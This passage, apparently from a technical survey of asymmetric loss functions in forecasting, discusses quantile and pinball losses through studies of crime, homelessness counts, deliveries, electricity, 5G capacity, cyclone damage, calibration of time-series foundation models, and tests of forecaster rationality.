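Berk brought these ideas to criminology in *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Forecasting in Criminal Justice Settings* (*Journal of Quantitative Criminology*, 2011, volume 27, pages 107 to 123). He wanted "procedures far more sensitive to the real consequences of forecasting errors". *All your loss are belong to Bayes* (2020) quotes this phrase in arguing that the usual symmetric losses are poorly suited to such sensitive fields.

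He used quantile regressions, which minimize pinball loss, for crime prevention. *Residual Value Forecasting Using Asymmetric Cost Functions* gives one of his examples, the number of robberies in an area, where a forecast that is too low could lead to a sharp rise in crime.

Forecasting a high quantile changes which areas the police watch, as well as how many robberies they expect. Suppose one neighborhood averages 4 robberies a month with a standard deviation of 2, and another averages 3.5 with a standard deviation of 4. A forecast of the mean ranks the first neighborhood higher. With a 9-to-1 pinball loss and roughly normal counts, the forecasts are 6.6 and 8.6, so the second ranks higher because its robberies are harder to predict. That makes sense if an unneeded patrol does little harm. Residents who object to being stopped by the police would say it does more, and a lower penalty ratio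 could reverse the order again.

*Spatio-Temporal Low Count Processes with Application to Violent Crime Events* (2013) forecasts weekly violent crimes in 188 census tracts. It reports that Berk proposed a quantile loss for police forecasts in 2008. Its own model produces a full probability distribution for each tract, from which the police can read any quantile. The paper suggests using the high percentiles to tell an unusual surge, which calls for more resources, from a random rise.

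The counts in these data are mostly 0, 1 or 2, which limits how finely a cost ratio can adjust the forecast. The Poisson distribution is the usual model for rare events. Under that model, a tract that averages 0.5 crimes a week has a 61% chance of no crimes in a given week and a 91% chance of at most one. Every quantile between those two levels is 1, so the best forecast is one crime at any cost ratio from about 1.6 to 10.

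### Counting homeless people in Los Angeles

Kriegler and Berk (2010), in *Small Area Estimation of the Homeless in Los Angeles*, applied pinball loss to a problem with much larger counts. In 2004 and 2005, enumerators visited all 244 census tracts in Los Angeles County where officials expected many homeless people, and a random sample of 265 others. That left 1,545 tracts with no count. Half of the sampled tracts had 12 homeless people or fewer, but the largest count was 282.

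Officials and the local homeless services authority generally thought it worse to underestimate a tract's homeless population than to overestimate it, because a shortage of shelter beds concerned them more than a few empty ones. Kriegler and Berk note that city politicians with tight budgets might consider overestimates worse. Kriegler and Berk trained boosting models on ten predictors, such as household income and the share of vacant housing, with cost ratios ranging from 1:10 to 10:1.

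With equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, the model's fitted counts never exceeded about 37. It underestimated all 22 sampled tracts that had at least 50 homeless people, typically by about 70 people. When underestimates were penalized 10 times as heavily as overestimates, the median error in those 22 tracts fell to one person, and the model underestimated only 15 of all 265 sampled tracts. A forecast at exactly the right quantile would underestimate about 24. Ordinary quantile regression had a median error of seven people in the 22 tracts and a wider spread of errors. The models had trained on all these tracts, so the comparison shows how closely each method fitted the data, not how well it would forecast unvisited tracts.

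Nine of the 11 tracts with more than 100 homeless people still had forecasts that were too low. Kriegler and Berk treat this as a shortcoming and suggest giving such tracts more weight in training. But even a perfect 10-to-1 forecast is too low in one case out of 11, and many of those cases will be among the tracts selected afterwards for their high counts.

The cost ratio also changed which predictors mattered. The share of owner-occupied homes was important with equal costs but much less important at 10 to 1. The share of minority residents made almost no difference with equal costs, but at 10 to 1 the forecast rose steeply once that share passed 90%. A variable can affect the upper part of a distribution without moving its middle, and adding a constant to a symmetric forecast would not capture this effect.

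Kriegler and Berk suggest comparing forecasts made with different loss weights to decide which tracts to count in person. If a tract's estimate is 30 when over- and underestimates are weighted equally, and 150 when underestimates are weighted 10 times as heavily, the county should probably send someone to count. If the two estimates are 30 and 40, a visit may not be worthwhile.

### Problems of estimation

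High quantiles are hard to estimate because few observations lie near them. With n independent observations, the standard error of an estimated quantile is approximately

√(τ(1 − τ)/n) / (height of the probability density at the quantile).

From 100 days of records, the pharmacy could estimate its mean demand with a standard error of 2 bags and the 90th percentile with a standard error of 3.4. At a cost ratio of 99, it would need the 99th percentile, which only about one of the 100 days would exceed, and the standard error would be about 7.5. If the pharmacy assumed that demand is normally distributed, it could calculate the 99th percentile from the estimated mean and standard deviation, with a standard error of about 3.9. But if that assumption is wrong, more data will not remove the resulting error.

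The shortage of data is worse in a model that sorts cases into groups, because each group needs its own quantile. Kriegler and Berk found that at 10 to 1, the forecast for a group of 25 tracts is the third-highest count. The two highest counts, which may matter most, don't affect the forecast, however large they are. Kriegler and Berk therefore allowed groups as small as five tracts so that high counts could influence the forecast. But the 10-to-1 quantile of five tracts is their highest count, which is a very noisy estimate.

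Separately fitted quantiles can also cross. Suppose the pharmacy fits straight lines to demand against the number of booked operations, x. The 80th percentile is 60 + 0.6x and the 90th is 80 + 0.5x. With 100 operations the forecasts are 120 and 130, but with 250 they are 210 and 205, which is impossible because a 90th percentile can't be below the 80th. Any two lines with different slopes cross somewhere, though possibly far outside the data. In Los Angeles, the 10-to-1 forecast was lower than the 5-to-1 forecast in 44 of the 1,545 unvisited tracts, by six people at most. Quantile regression forests, a variant of random forests, avoid crossing because they estimate one distribution for each case and take all the quantiles from it. Kriegler and Berk rejected them because the trees stay the same whatever the cost ratio, so they don't show which predictors matter for high counts.

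Boosting and neural networks use the slope of the loss to adjust their forecasts, but the slope of pinball loss doesn't depend on the size of the error. For the pharmacy, it is 9 for every shortage and 1 in the opposite direction for every surplus, whether the error is one bag or 50. The slope also jumps at zero error, so training steps don't shrink as the forecast gets close. The curvature is zero everywhere except at that jump, which causes problems for boosting programs that use curvature to set the size of each step. Programmers often replace the kink at zero with a smooth curve. Kriegler and Berk's algorithm uses the slopes only to form groups, then moves each group's forecast by the appropriate quantile of its remaining errors.

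*Residual Value Forecasting Using Asymmetric Cost Functions* similarly smooths asymmetric squared error for its neural network, replacing the jump between the two weights with a steep S-shaped curve. This was probably unnecessary, because the slope of that loss has no jump: it shrinks to zero as the error approaches zero from either side.

Expectiles and LINEX forecasts make fuller use of the data than quantiles do, but a single bad record can distort them. Suppose a clerk types 300 instead of 100 for one of the pharmacy's last 1,000 days:

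| Loss | Best order from correct records | Best order with the typing error |
|---|---|---|
| Pinball, 9 to 1 | 125.6 | 125.7 |
| Squared, 9 to 1 | 117.2 | 117.9 |
| LINEX, a = 0.1 | 120 | 231 |

The LINEX forecast nearly doubles because exp(0.1 × 300) is larger than the sum of all the other terms. Kriegler and Berk preferred a loss based on absolute errors partly because, with squared errors, a few very large counts would have dominated the analysis. Earlier research had also given them reason to doubt the accuracy of counts of homeless people. But if the 300 was a real emergency, a hospital may want its forecast to reflect it.

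### Units and logarithms

The parameter a in LINEX depends on the unit of measurement. If the pharmacy starts counting in boxes of ten, mean demand is 10 boxes and the standard deviation is 2. Leaving a at 0.1 gives an order of 10 + 0.1 × 4/2 = 10.2 boxes, or 102 bags instead of 120. To keep the same loss, the pharmacy has to raise a to 1. Pinball loss and asymmetric squared error don't have this problem, because a change of unit multiplies every loss by the same number.

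All three losses still penalize a given error equally, whether the quantity is large or small. Helgerth and Christmann (2026), in *Ratio-based Loss Functions*, give the example of a drug dose based on body weight. An error of 2 kg hardly matters for a man of 80 kg, but a child of 8 kg whose weight is recorded as 10 kg would get a dose 25% too high. They prove that a loss based on the difference between forecast and outcome can't depend only on relative errors unless it is zero everywhere, and they survey losses based on the ratio instead.

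The simplest way to work with ratios is to take logarithms, but this can introduce an unintended bias. Squared error on the logarithm of demand treats a forecast of twice the outcome and a forecast of half the outcome as equally bad. If demand is log-normal with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the best forecast under this loss is 98. The asymmetric LINEX loss, applied to the difference in logarithms with a = 1, gives exactly the mean. Whether a loss favors high or low forecasts therefore depends on the scale. Quantiles avoid this problem because the 90th percentile of log demand converts back to the 90th percentile of demand.

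### Shifting a finished forecast

With a correct probability for a yes-or-no event, an analyst can apply any cost ratio later without more information. But a forecast of a quantity's mean doesn't show how far the outcome may fall above or below it, so an analyst who wants to adjust the forecast afterwards has to estimate that from past errors.

The usual method is to add a constant to every forecast from the finished model, chosen to minimize the asymmetric loss on data the model did not train on. Under pinball loss, this constant is the τ-quantile of the model's errors on that data, about 26 bags for the pharmacy. One constant is enough if the errors have the same distribution for every case. If their spread grows in proportion to the forecast, adding a percentage of the forecast works better.

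*Residual Value Forecasting Using Asymmetric Cost Functions* compares such a percentage with direct training on data from a German carmaker, covering 150,000 leased cars that it had resold. The company sets its leasing rates from a forecast of each car's resale price, as a percentage of the list price. A forecast that is too high cuts into the profit on the contract, while one that is too low may put customers off because the rate looks expensive. The researchers treated forecasts that were too high as the worse error and scored every method by asymmetric squared error on 30% of the cars. These are some of their results, with lower numbers better:

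| Method | 10 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 2 to 1 | Equal costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, unadjusted | 55.1 | 58.1 | 67.0 | 81.9 |
| Best linear model with percentage markdown | 25.4 | 36.5 | 57.9 | 81.6 |
| Linear quantile regression | 22.4 | 32.7 | 54.5 | 80.9 |
| Best nonlinear model with percentage markdown | 22.1 | 30.6 | 46.5 | 63.6 |
| Neural network trained on pinball loss | 20.0 | 28.9 | 47.1 | 66.2 |
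| Neural network trained on asymmetric squared error | 21.2 | 29.7 | 47.3 | 66.1 |

The study's introduction concludes that direct training is superior, but the table only partly supports this. Among linear models, quantile regression beat the markdown at every cost ratio, though at 10 to 1 the markdown alone achieved about 90% of quantile regression's improvement over unadjusted regression. Among nonlinear models, the markdown gave the best results when a forecast that was too high cost at most twice as much as one that was too low. Direct training did better at higher ratios, by up to 10%.

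The comparison among nonlinear models also mixes the effect of the markdown with the effect of a better model. The markdown was applied to the best of many candidate models, which was already about 4% better than the neural networks when costs were equal. Direct training on the asymmetric loss might have won more often with that same model. The loss itself may not have mattered much. The network trained on pinball loss beat the one trained on the scored loss at every unequal cost ratio, even though pinball loss targets a quantile rather than an expectile.

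Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *A graphical analysis of cost-sensitive regression problems*, favors a shift because costs change. A retailer's cost of excess stock, for example, depends on how full the warehouse is and may vary from day to day. Retraining the model each time would be impractical, so he recommends *reframing*, which means keeping the model and changing only the shift. The shift then acts like a classifier's decision threshold.

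If users can shift a forecast, it is misleading to compare models before shifting them. Hernández-Orallo gives the errors of three models on ten cases and considers a forecast that is too low four times as costly as one that is too high. Adding the best constant to each model changes the ranking:

| Model | Average absolute error | Total cost as it stands | Total cost after the best shift |
|---|---|---|---|
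| First | 0.82 | 25.3 | 18.0 |
| Second | 0.99 | 24.9 | 14.6 |
| Third | 1.17 | 15.3 | 15.3 |

The third model is the least accurate of the three but looks by far the cheapest, because its forecasts already tend to be too high. After shifting, the second model is slightly cheaper. (With only ten cases, and shifts chosen on those same cases, this is purely an illustration.)

Hernández-Orallo plots each model's total overestimation against its total underestimation as the shift varies, and proves that the area above the resulting curve is proportional to the variance of the model's errors. A model's constant bias therefore doesn't affect the area, which is appropriate if users can correct that bias. But the variance summarizes performance over all shifts, so it can be a poor guide to performance at any particular penalty ratio. The second model has the largest error variance of the three, mostly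 because of one forecast that was much too high, but a 4 to 1 ratio penalizes that error lightly.

A constant shift still ignores differences in uncertainty between cases, which Christoffersen and Diebold showed to matter. One remedy is to let the adjustment depend on the predictors, as in *Interpretable cost-sensitive regression through one-step boosting* (Decorte, Raymaekers and Verdonck, 2023). This method takes a single boosting step instead of the usual many, which keeps the correction simple enough to inspect.

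Another remedy is to forecast the spread as well as the mean. A pharmacy that expects to need 100 bags tomorrow, with a standard deviation of 30, can add 1.28 × 30 and order 138. *Proper scoring rules for evaluating asymmetry in density forecasting* (Iacopini, Ravazzolo and Rossini, 2020) extends this reasoning to forecasts of the whole distribution, because a forecast of the mean is inadequate for any user whose loss is not quadratic. A shelter manager who fears a shortage of beds and a budget officer who fears paying for empty ones can then use the same model, each taking the quantile that suits their own loss function.

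## Asymmetric losses in use: deliveries, power, networks and storms

The hospital pharmacy knew that the loss was 9 for a missing bag and 1 for a spare one. Real organizations have to work out these figures, which can differ between sites.

### Packages at Amazon's delivery stations

Amazon's delivery stations schedule staff and routes a week ahead from a forecast of how many packages will arrive. *Node-Level Financial Optimization in Demand Forecasting Through Dynamic Cost Asymmetry* (Casadei, Grupp and colleagues, 2025) lists the costs of each kind of error. When fewer packages arrive than forecast, Amazon pays contractors for canceled routes and has too many people at work. When more arrive, it pays for overtime, hands packages to more expensive carriers, and loses some future sales because deliveries are late. The relative size of these costs varies by station. For example, high wages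 make idle staff expensive at German stations near the Swiss border.

For each station, the team estimated two costs per package, which define a pinball loss. They divided the past cost of each kind of error by the number of packages involved. They gave recent weeks up to ten times the weight of older ones and subtracted costs they attributed to a later forecast, issued one day ahead.

They kept the existing forecast rather than training a model on this loss. They assumed that the forecast's errors follow a normal distribution centered on zero, and shifted the forecast to the point with the lowest expected cost. If a surplus package in the forecast costs twice as much as a missing one, the quantile rule gives the 33rd percentile. A station with a forecast of 10,000 packages and a standard deviation of 1,000 should then plan for about 9,570. A feedback step adds the average past errors of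 the forecast and of the cost estimates to the calculation, so the shift adapts if the assumptions fail.

Casadei and colleagues estimate that perfect forecasts would have saved the European network $25.7 million in 2024. In a backtest, the shift would have saved $5.1 million, or 19.8% of that amount. The first pilot, in Italy, had not yet started. Simple averages of past costs, without the extra weight on recent weeks or the correction for the later forecast, would have saved $4.7 million.

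On average, about 40% of a shift in the forecast reduced the error and the other 60% increased it, so a shift of 100 packages would raise the absolute error by 20 packages. The adjusted forecasts would therefore probably score worse on an ordinary accuracy measure, even though they save money by making more of the cheaper errors.

The weakest assumption is that every package of error costs the same. The team itself lists no cost for warehouse overstaffing when volume is up to 5% below the forecast, because workers take voluntary time off. The researchers defend the assumption on the grounds that past costs per package predict later ones with 84% accuracy. But the average cost can be stable from week to week even if large errors cost more per package than small ones. The $5.1 million figure depends on the same assumption, because the backtest values each package of avoided error at the average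 cost.

### Electricity demand and inflated forecasts

A grid operator that forecasts too much demand wastes fuel on power plants it doesn't need, but if it forecasts too little, it may have to start expensive reserve plants, cut off customers, or buy emergency power, often at more than $1,000 per megawatt-hour. In *Reliable Grid Forecasting*, Hong and Lee (2026) studied this problem using hourly demand in California from November 2023 to November 2025.

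Hong and Lee first tried to measure the cost ratio from market prices. An operator that forecasts too little has to buy the missing power at the real-time price instead of the day-ahead price. They took the average amount by which the real-time price exceeded the day-ahead price and divided it by the average amount by which the real-time price fell below the day-ahead price. In 2025, the ratio was between 0.71 and 0.78, depending on the area. Taken literally, this means the operator should forecast between the 41st and 44th percentiles, slightly below the median.

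Hong and Lee reject that conclusion because average prices do not capture the full cost of a shortage. They propose multiplying the ratio by a "reliability premium" that the operator chooses and discloses, and never aiming below the median. Others can then inspect the operator's choice, but the target depends mostly on that choice and little on the measured ratio. An operator with a ratio of 0.78 would need a premium of 11.5 to reach the 90th percentile.

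Hong and Lee's main concern is *forecast inflation*, which means raising every forecast whether or not demand is uncertain. They measure safety partly by the reserve needed to cover the shortfall in 99.5% of hours. Adding 1,000 megawatts to every forecast cuts this reserve by 1,000 megawatts, but they call this "fake safety" because the operator has already scheduled the same amount of extra power.

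The training loss combines pinball losses at the 2.5%, 50% and 97.5% levels, with four times as much weight on the outer two. To prevent inflated forecasts, it includes two penalties on the median forecast 24 hours ahead. One grows with the average amount by which the median exceeds demand. The other applies when the median is too high in more than a set share of hours. The operator can still get a safety margin by scheduling from a higher quantile, but penalizing that quantile's bias would cancel the asymmetry.

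Hong and Lee took four neural networks trained on squared error and trained them further with the new losses. These are the average biases in megawatts, where a positive number means that the forecasts were too high:

| Model | Squared error | Pinball losses | Pinball losses with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| iTransformer | +109 | +1,862 | +456 |
| S-Mamba | +244 | +405 | +508 |
| PowerMamba | +371 | +480 | +2,027 |
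| Mamba-ProbTSF | +177 | +355 | −326 |

The penalties removed three quarters of iTransformer's inflation and cut its average percentage error from 10.1% to 5.0%. But they increased the inflation of two other models and made the fourth forecast too low. With the penalties, PowerMamba had the lowest reserve requirement, 7.4%, but its percentage error more than doubled to 9.0%, which is the fake safety the penalties were meant to prevent. iTransformer also started out poor in this comparison. Its error after squared-error training was 9.3%, against 4.2% in a separate test that retrained the models every 90 days.

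Asymmetry may not have caused the inflation. The outer quantile levels are symmetric and have equal weights, and pinball loss at the 50% level penalizes errors in both directions equally, so this loss does not favor a median that is too high. Differences between the training and test periods, or a poor fit, seem more likely. The penalties can't prevent such problems because they apply only to the training data. Hong and Lee did not test the simplest alternative, adding a margin to the squared-error forecasts, and they did not calculate what any of the forecasts would have cost.

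### Capacity in a mobile network

A 5G operator divides its radio capacity into blocks and allocates them to antenna beams in advance. Too few blocks mean poor service and possibly contract penalties, while too many waste energy. In *Goal-Oriented Probabilistic Forecasting for Dynamic PRB Allocation in 5G Networks*, Larumbe-Lizarraga, Pereira and Vaca-Rubio (2026) assumed that a shortage is nine times as bad as a surplus of the same size, so the best allocation is the 90th percentile of predicted demand.

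They trained models on five weeks of hourly traffic from 150 beams and tested them on 450 others, forecasting a full week at a time. The first test was in week 6, straight after the training period, and the second was in week 11. Some models learned a normal distribution for each hour by maximum likelihood, which does not involve the costs, and the researchers then took the 90th percentile of that distribution. This is a form of adjustment afterwards. The costs below weight shortages by 0.9 and surpluses by 0.1:

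| Model | Training | Forecast used | Cost, week 6 | Cost, week 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARIMA (a classical statistical model) | Squared error | Single value | 0.117 | 0.155 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | Squared error | Single value | 0.133 | 0.135 |
| LSTM | Normal distribution | 90th percentile | 0.081 | 0.139 |
| DeepAR (a recurrent network) | Normal distribution | 90th percentile | 0.084 | 0.114 |
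| DeepAR | Pinball loss | 90th percentile | 0.082 | 0.121 |
| TFT (a transformer) | Pinball loss | 90th percentile | 0.075 | 0.116 |

The paper's headline result is that TFT cut costs by up to 43.6% compared with the squared-error LSTM, which the paper calls the strongest conventional baseline. SARIMA was stronger than the LSTM in week 6, and TFT's reduction against SARIMA is 36%.

Most of this gain does not require asymmetric training. In week 6, the LSTM that learned a normal distribution cost 39% less than the squared-error LSTM. In the most direct test of the training loss, which compared two versions of DeepAR, pinball training lowered the cost by 2% in week 6 and raised it by 6% in week 11. Larumbe-Lizarraga and colleagues suggest that pinball-trained models fit the quantiles of the training period too closely, so their performance drops more when traffic changes. They consider the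 normal distribution safer for an operator that can't retrain regularly.

The assumed ratio of shortage cost to surplus cost matters more than the choice of training loss. Given the average shortages and surpluses in week 6, using TFT's 90th percentile costs less than using SARIMA's forecast only if a shortage costs more than about 3.8 times as much as a surplus. An operator with a lower ratio should choose a lower percentile.

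The costs also leave out the energy an operator can save by switching off a cell when its allocated capacity falls to 10% or less. The squared-error LSTM allowed this in 28% of hours in week 6, and TFT in none. The researchers treat this as a tradeoff for reliable service, but a loss proportional to unused capacity cannot represent the savings from a complete shutdown.

### Cyclone damage in Zhejiang

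*OmniCyRisk* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) forecasts four effects of tropical cyclones in the 90 counties of Zhejiang province, on China's east coast: the number of people affected, the area of cropland affected, the number of damaged buildings and the economic loss. The data cover 20 cyclones between 2012 and 2022. The researchers give underestimates five times the weight of overestimates because missing a serious impact is harmful, but they don't derive the ratio from any estimate of that harm.

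Impacts range from zero to hundreds of thousands of people, so the loss is the squared error in log₁₀(1 + impact), multiplied by 5 if the forecast is too low. If a cyclone affects 1,000 people in a county, a forecast of 100 has a loss of about 5 and a forecast of 10,000 has a loss of about 1. The underestimate is off by 900 people and the overestimate by 9,000, so the penalty per person of error is about 50 times as large for the underestimate.

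This is less cautious than it sounds, because squared error on a log scale also pulls forecasts below the mean, as it did slightly for the pharmacy. Suppose the possible impacts in a county are log-normal, with about two thirds of them within a factor of three of the median. With 5-to-1 weights, the best forecast is 2.0 times the median. The mean is 1.8 times the median, so the weights do little more than undo the effect of the logarithm.

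If two thirds of the possible impacts lie within a factor of ten of the median, the best forecast is 4.3 times the median, while the mean is 14 times the median. An agency that added up such forecasts over many storms would greatly underestimate the total damage. Uncertainty this wide is realistic, since the model's forecast was within a factor of about ten of the actual impact in only 72.5% of the cases where an impact occurred.

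Yang and colleagues trained all their comparison models with the same 5-to-1 loss, so their results don't show whether the asymmetry helped. Their model, which learns four types of impact together, had a reliability score of 0.685, against 0.675 for four separate networks of the same design, one for each type. This difference reflects the value of joint learning.

The score favors high forecasts. It combines the detection of affected counties, the share of forecasts within a factor of ten, and a measure that penalizes only underestimates. If a cyclone affects 1,000 people, a forecast of 9,000 gets full marks on all three, so the score can reward inflated forecasts, much as the reserve measure did in California. An overestimate lowers the score only if it is more than about tenfold or raises a false alarm in an unaffected county. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not translate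 directly into better decisions.

### Comparing the evidence

| Application | Cost ratio | Symmetric model adjusted afterwards | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon deliveries | Measured at each station | Yes, but with no directly trained model to compare | Money, in a backtest |
| California electricity | Measured from prices, then raised by judgment | Not tested | Percentage error, reserves and bias |
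| 5G capacity | Assumed, 9 to 1 | Yes, and about as good as pinball training | Cost at the assumed ratio |
| Zhejiang cyclones | Assumed, 5 to 1 | Not tested | Reliability score |

The cost ratio largely determines how much an asymmetric method appears to save. If errors follow a normal distribution, moving from the mean to the optimal quantile cuts the expected pinball loss by 9% at a ratio of 2 to 1, by 20% at 3 to 1 and by 56% at 9 to 1. A study that assumes 9 to 1 will therefore report large savings even with an ordinary model. Amazon's 20% saving is smaller than the 5G result but more informative, because its cost ratios come from recorded costs.

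Only the 5G study compared asymmetric training with adjustment after training, and it found little difference. The four applications therefore give good reason to weigh errors by direction, but almost no evidence that the weighting has to be part of the training loss.

### Quantiles from pretrained models

Adjusting forecasts afterwards is becoming easier because many forecasters no longer have to train a model. A *time-series foundation model* learns from a large collection of past series and can then forecast a new one without further training. *t₀* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of these models now output quantiles at fixed levels. *It's TIME* (2026) lists Google's TimesFM 2.5, Amazon's Chronos-2, Salesforce's Moirai 2.0 and TiRex among them. Others, including the first Moirai according to *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026), produce a full distribution from which users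 can calculate quantiles.

Meyer and colleagues' model t0-alpha outputs the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles. A user with a cost ratio of 9 can read off the 90th percentile, and a user whose ratio requires a percentile between two of these can interpolate. For the pharmacy, the 75th and 90th percentiles would ideally be 113.5 and 125.6 bags. A cost ratio of 5 requires the 83rd percentile, which interpolation puts at 120 bags, close to the correct 119.

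Ratios above 9 are harder because the training loss of t0-alpha includes no percentiles below the 10th or above the 90th. A user with a ratio of 99 would have to extrapolate to the 99th. The outputs also describe each time step separately. If the pharmacy ordered once a week, adding up seven daily 90th percentiles would give 879 bags, but with independent daily demand, the 90th percentile of the weekly total is 768.

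The models are fairly accurate on GIFT-Eval, a widely used benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks. Its main score averages pinball losses at nine levels from 10% to 90%, which weight under-forecasts relative to over-forecasts at ratios from 1:9 to 9:1. Meyer and colleagues report that the leading model, TimesFM-3.0, has 46% of the loss of a forecast that repeats the value from one season earlier. Chronos-2 has 49%.

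A good average loss does not guarantee that 90% of outcomes fall below the 90th percentile. Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that five pretrained models were better calibrated than two baselines and not systematically overconfident or underconfident. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) is less reassuring. It tested 14 models on 55 data sets and measured the average gap between each quantile's level and the share of outcomes below it. It also tried recalibrating each model on the earliest 20% of the forecasts:

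| Model | Average gap, percentage points | Change after recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 5.0 | −16% |
| Chronos-Bolt-Base | 5.1 | −12% |
| Chronos-2 | 6.4 | −40% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 7.4 | −51% |
| Sundial | 14.7 | −58% |

These gaps pool all forecast horizons, as Adler and colleagues did, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. The gaps were about 40% larger on average when measured at each horizon separately.

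Small errors in a model's percentiles do little harm, but large ones can be expensive. If a model's 90th percentile is really the 85th, the user is acting on a cost ratio of 5.7 instead of 9, which would raise the pharmacy's expected cost by only 3%. Sundial's 80% intervals contained only 40% of outcomes. If it missed equally often on both sides, its 90th percentile was really the 70th, and using it would cost the pharmacy 38% more than necessary.

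The recalibration relabels the model's quantiles. If 90% of past outcomes fell below the model's 94th percentile, the user treats that percentile as the 90th. In one series of traffic data, this raised the coverage of Chronos-2's 90% intervals from 77% to 91%. But if a model's highest percentile is the 90th and it turns out to be too low, the user has no higher one to relabel.

Relabeling also moves every forecast in the same direction, so it can't correct errors that depend on the situation. When Chronos-T5-Small predicted congestion on Seattle's roads, 29% of speeds exceeded its 90th percentile, although its quantiles looked well calibrated overall. A traffic manager who used that percentile only during congestion would act on a cost ratio of about 2.4 instead of 9.

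## Inferring a forecaster's loss from its errors

A forecaster whose errors are mostly in one direction may be making a mistake, like the badly calibrated model of Seattle's traffic, or may be choosing the error with the smaller loss. Economists face this ambiguity whenever the forecasts of a central bank or finance ministry are too high or too low on average.

For decades, most tests assumed that forecasters minimize squared error. If so, a *rational* forecaster, one that makes the best use of the available information, makes errors that average zero and can't be predicted from anything known in advance. The standard test, from a 1969 paper by Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz, regresses outcomes on forecasts and checks whether the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. Rational forecasters with an asymmetric loss tend to fail it because their best forecast is biased.

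*Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) showed that the test can also pass forecasters it should fail. Suppose a city lowers its revenue forecasts by $3 million to be safe, but its model overestimates revenue by $3 million on average. The errors average zero, so the forecasts look unbiased despite the faulty model.

### Estimating the asymmetry

The same three economists had a more general method, which they published as *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss* (2005). It assumes that the forecaster's loss belongs to the family

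[α + (1 − 2α) × 1(e < 0)] × |e|^p,

where 1(e < 0) is 1 if the forecast was too high and 0 otherwise. Errors from low forecasts have a weight of α, and errors from high forecasts a weight of 1 − α. Setting p to 1 gives pinball loss, and setting it to 2 gives asymmetric squared error. The researcher chooses p and estimates α from the errors.

If a forecast minimizes the expected loss, the forecaster could not have improved it by using anything known at the time. This implies that

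E[v × (1(e < 0) − α) × |e|^(p−1)] = 0

for every *instrument* v, meaning a variable the forecaster knew, such as the previous error. A constant also counts as an instrument. When p is 2, the condition says that nobody could have predicted the errors after multiplying the positive ones by α and the negative ones by 1 − α. The researcher doesn't need to know how the forecaster made the forecasts.

Suppose the city's revenue forecasts had these errors over ten years, in millions of dollars:

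+4, +2, −1, +6, +3, −2, +5, +1, +3, +3

With p = 1 and a constant as the only instrument, α is the share of errors that are negative, 2/10 or 0.2. A forecast that is too high is therefore (1 − 0.2)/0.2 = 4 times as bad as one that is too low by the same amount. The standard error of α is √(0.2 × 0.8/10), or 0.13, so ten years of errors are not much evidence. A forecaster aiming for the median would get a split at least this uneven 11% of the time.

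With p = 2, α is the negative errors' share of the total absolute error, which is 3/30, or 0.1. The same record now implies that the forecaster treats a high forecast as nine times as bad as a low one that misses by the same amount. With these weights, the positive and negative errors balance, since 27 × 0.1 = 3 × 0.9.

### Testing for rationality

With a constant as the only instrument, some value of α fits any record that contains errors in both directions, so the method can't detect irrationality. When there are more instruments, each implies its own α, and these values should differ only by chance if the forecaster is rational and has a fixed loss.

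Suppose the city has made 100 forecasts, half in booms and half in slumps, and 20 were too high. Fifteen of those came in booms and five in slumps, so α appears to be 0.3 in booms and 0.1 in slumps. For pinball loss, a simple version of the *overidentification test* compares both values with the overall 0.2:

J = 50 × (0.3 − 0.2)²/0.16 + 50 × (0.1 − 0.2)²/0.16 = 6.25.

The 0.16 is α(1 − α). If a single α were correct, J would follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom (the number of instruments minus one) and exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. The test therefore rejects rationality. With α = 0.2, the city would have done better to forecast less revenue in booms and more in slumps.

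A rejection may also mean that the researcher has assumed the wrong loss. If the city has reserves in booms, a shortfall may do less harm then, so the true α would be higher. Failing to reject is also weak evidence with few forecasts. The same percentages from 40 forecasts would give a J of only 2.5.

### Findings on official forecasters

In an early version of their paper on flexible loss, the three economists studied IMF and OECD forecasts of budget balances in the G7 countries, with about 20 annual forecasts for each country. The IMF's current-year forecasts for Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States were too pessimistic in 15 or 17 years out of 20. Under pinball loss, this gives an α of 0.25 or 0.15, so optimistic errors were weighted three to six times as heavily as pessimistic ones. At the 5% level, 36 tests rejected the combination of rationality and symmetric loss, but only seven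 rejected rationality once α was free to vary.

*Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* covers 108 participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters who each forecast US nominal output growth for at least 20 quarters. Ninety of them underpredicted growth on average. Most estimates of α were between 0.3 and 0.5, so a modest asymmetry could explain the bias. At α = 0.4, an overprediction is 1.5 times as bad as an underprediction of the same size.

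Elliott and colleagues tried seven sets of instruments. Depending on the set, between 19 and 56 of the 108 forecasters failed the test that assumed symmetric loss. When α could vary, four of the seven sets produced no failures. A well-behaved test should reject about five of 108 rational forecasters by chance, so counts of zero suggest that this test rarely rejects anyone in samples this short. The results are therefore weaker support for rationality than they appear, and Elliott and colleagues themselves warn that the test's power is probably weak.

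A smaller survey lists each forecaster's affiliation, which makes it possible to check the theory that academics have less reason than other forecasters to favor one kind of error. At the 10% level, the test rejected the combination of rationality and symmetric loss for none of the six academics, one of the 12 industry economists and six of the 15 bank economists. The pattern fits the theory, though the groups are very small.

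Much of the later work concerns the *Greenbook*, the forecasts that Federal Reserve staff prepare before each meeting on interest rates. Christina and David Romer had found in 2000 that its inflation forecasts were unbiased. *Bias in Federal Reserve Inflation Forecasts* (Carmona 2005) showed that the forecasts were too low before Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979 and too high afterwards, so the two biases had canceled out. Under asymmetric squared error, underprediction was a third as bad as overprediction before Volcker and four times as bad afterwards. With these asymmetries, the test no longer rejected the hypothesis that the forecasts were rational.

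Carmona argues that the Federal Reserve came to fear inflation above its target more than inflation below it. But a separate α for each period can account for almost any bias that changes sign. The staff may instead have been slow to recognize that inflation was rising in the 1970s and falling in the 1980s, though Carmona argues that slow learning doesn't easily explain how long the biases lasted or why they reversed.

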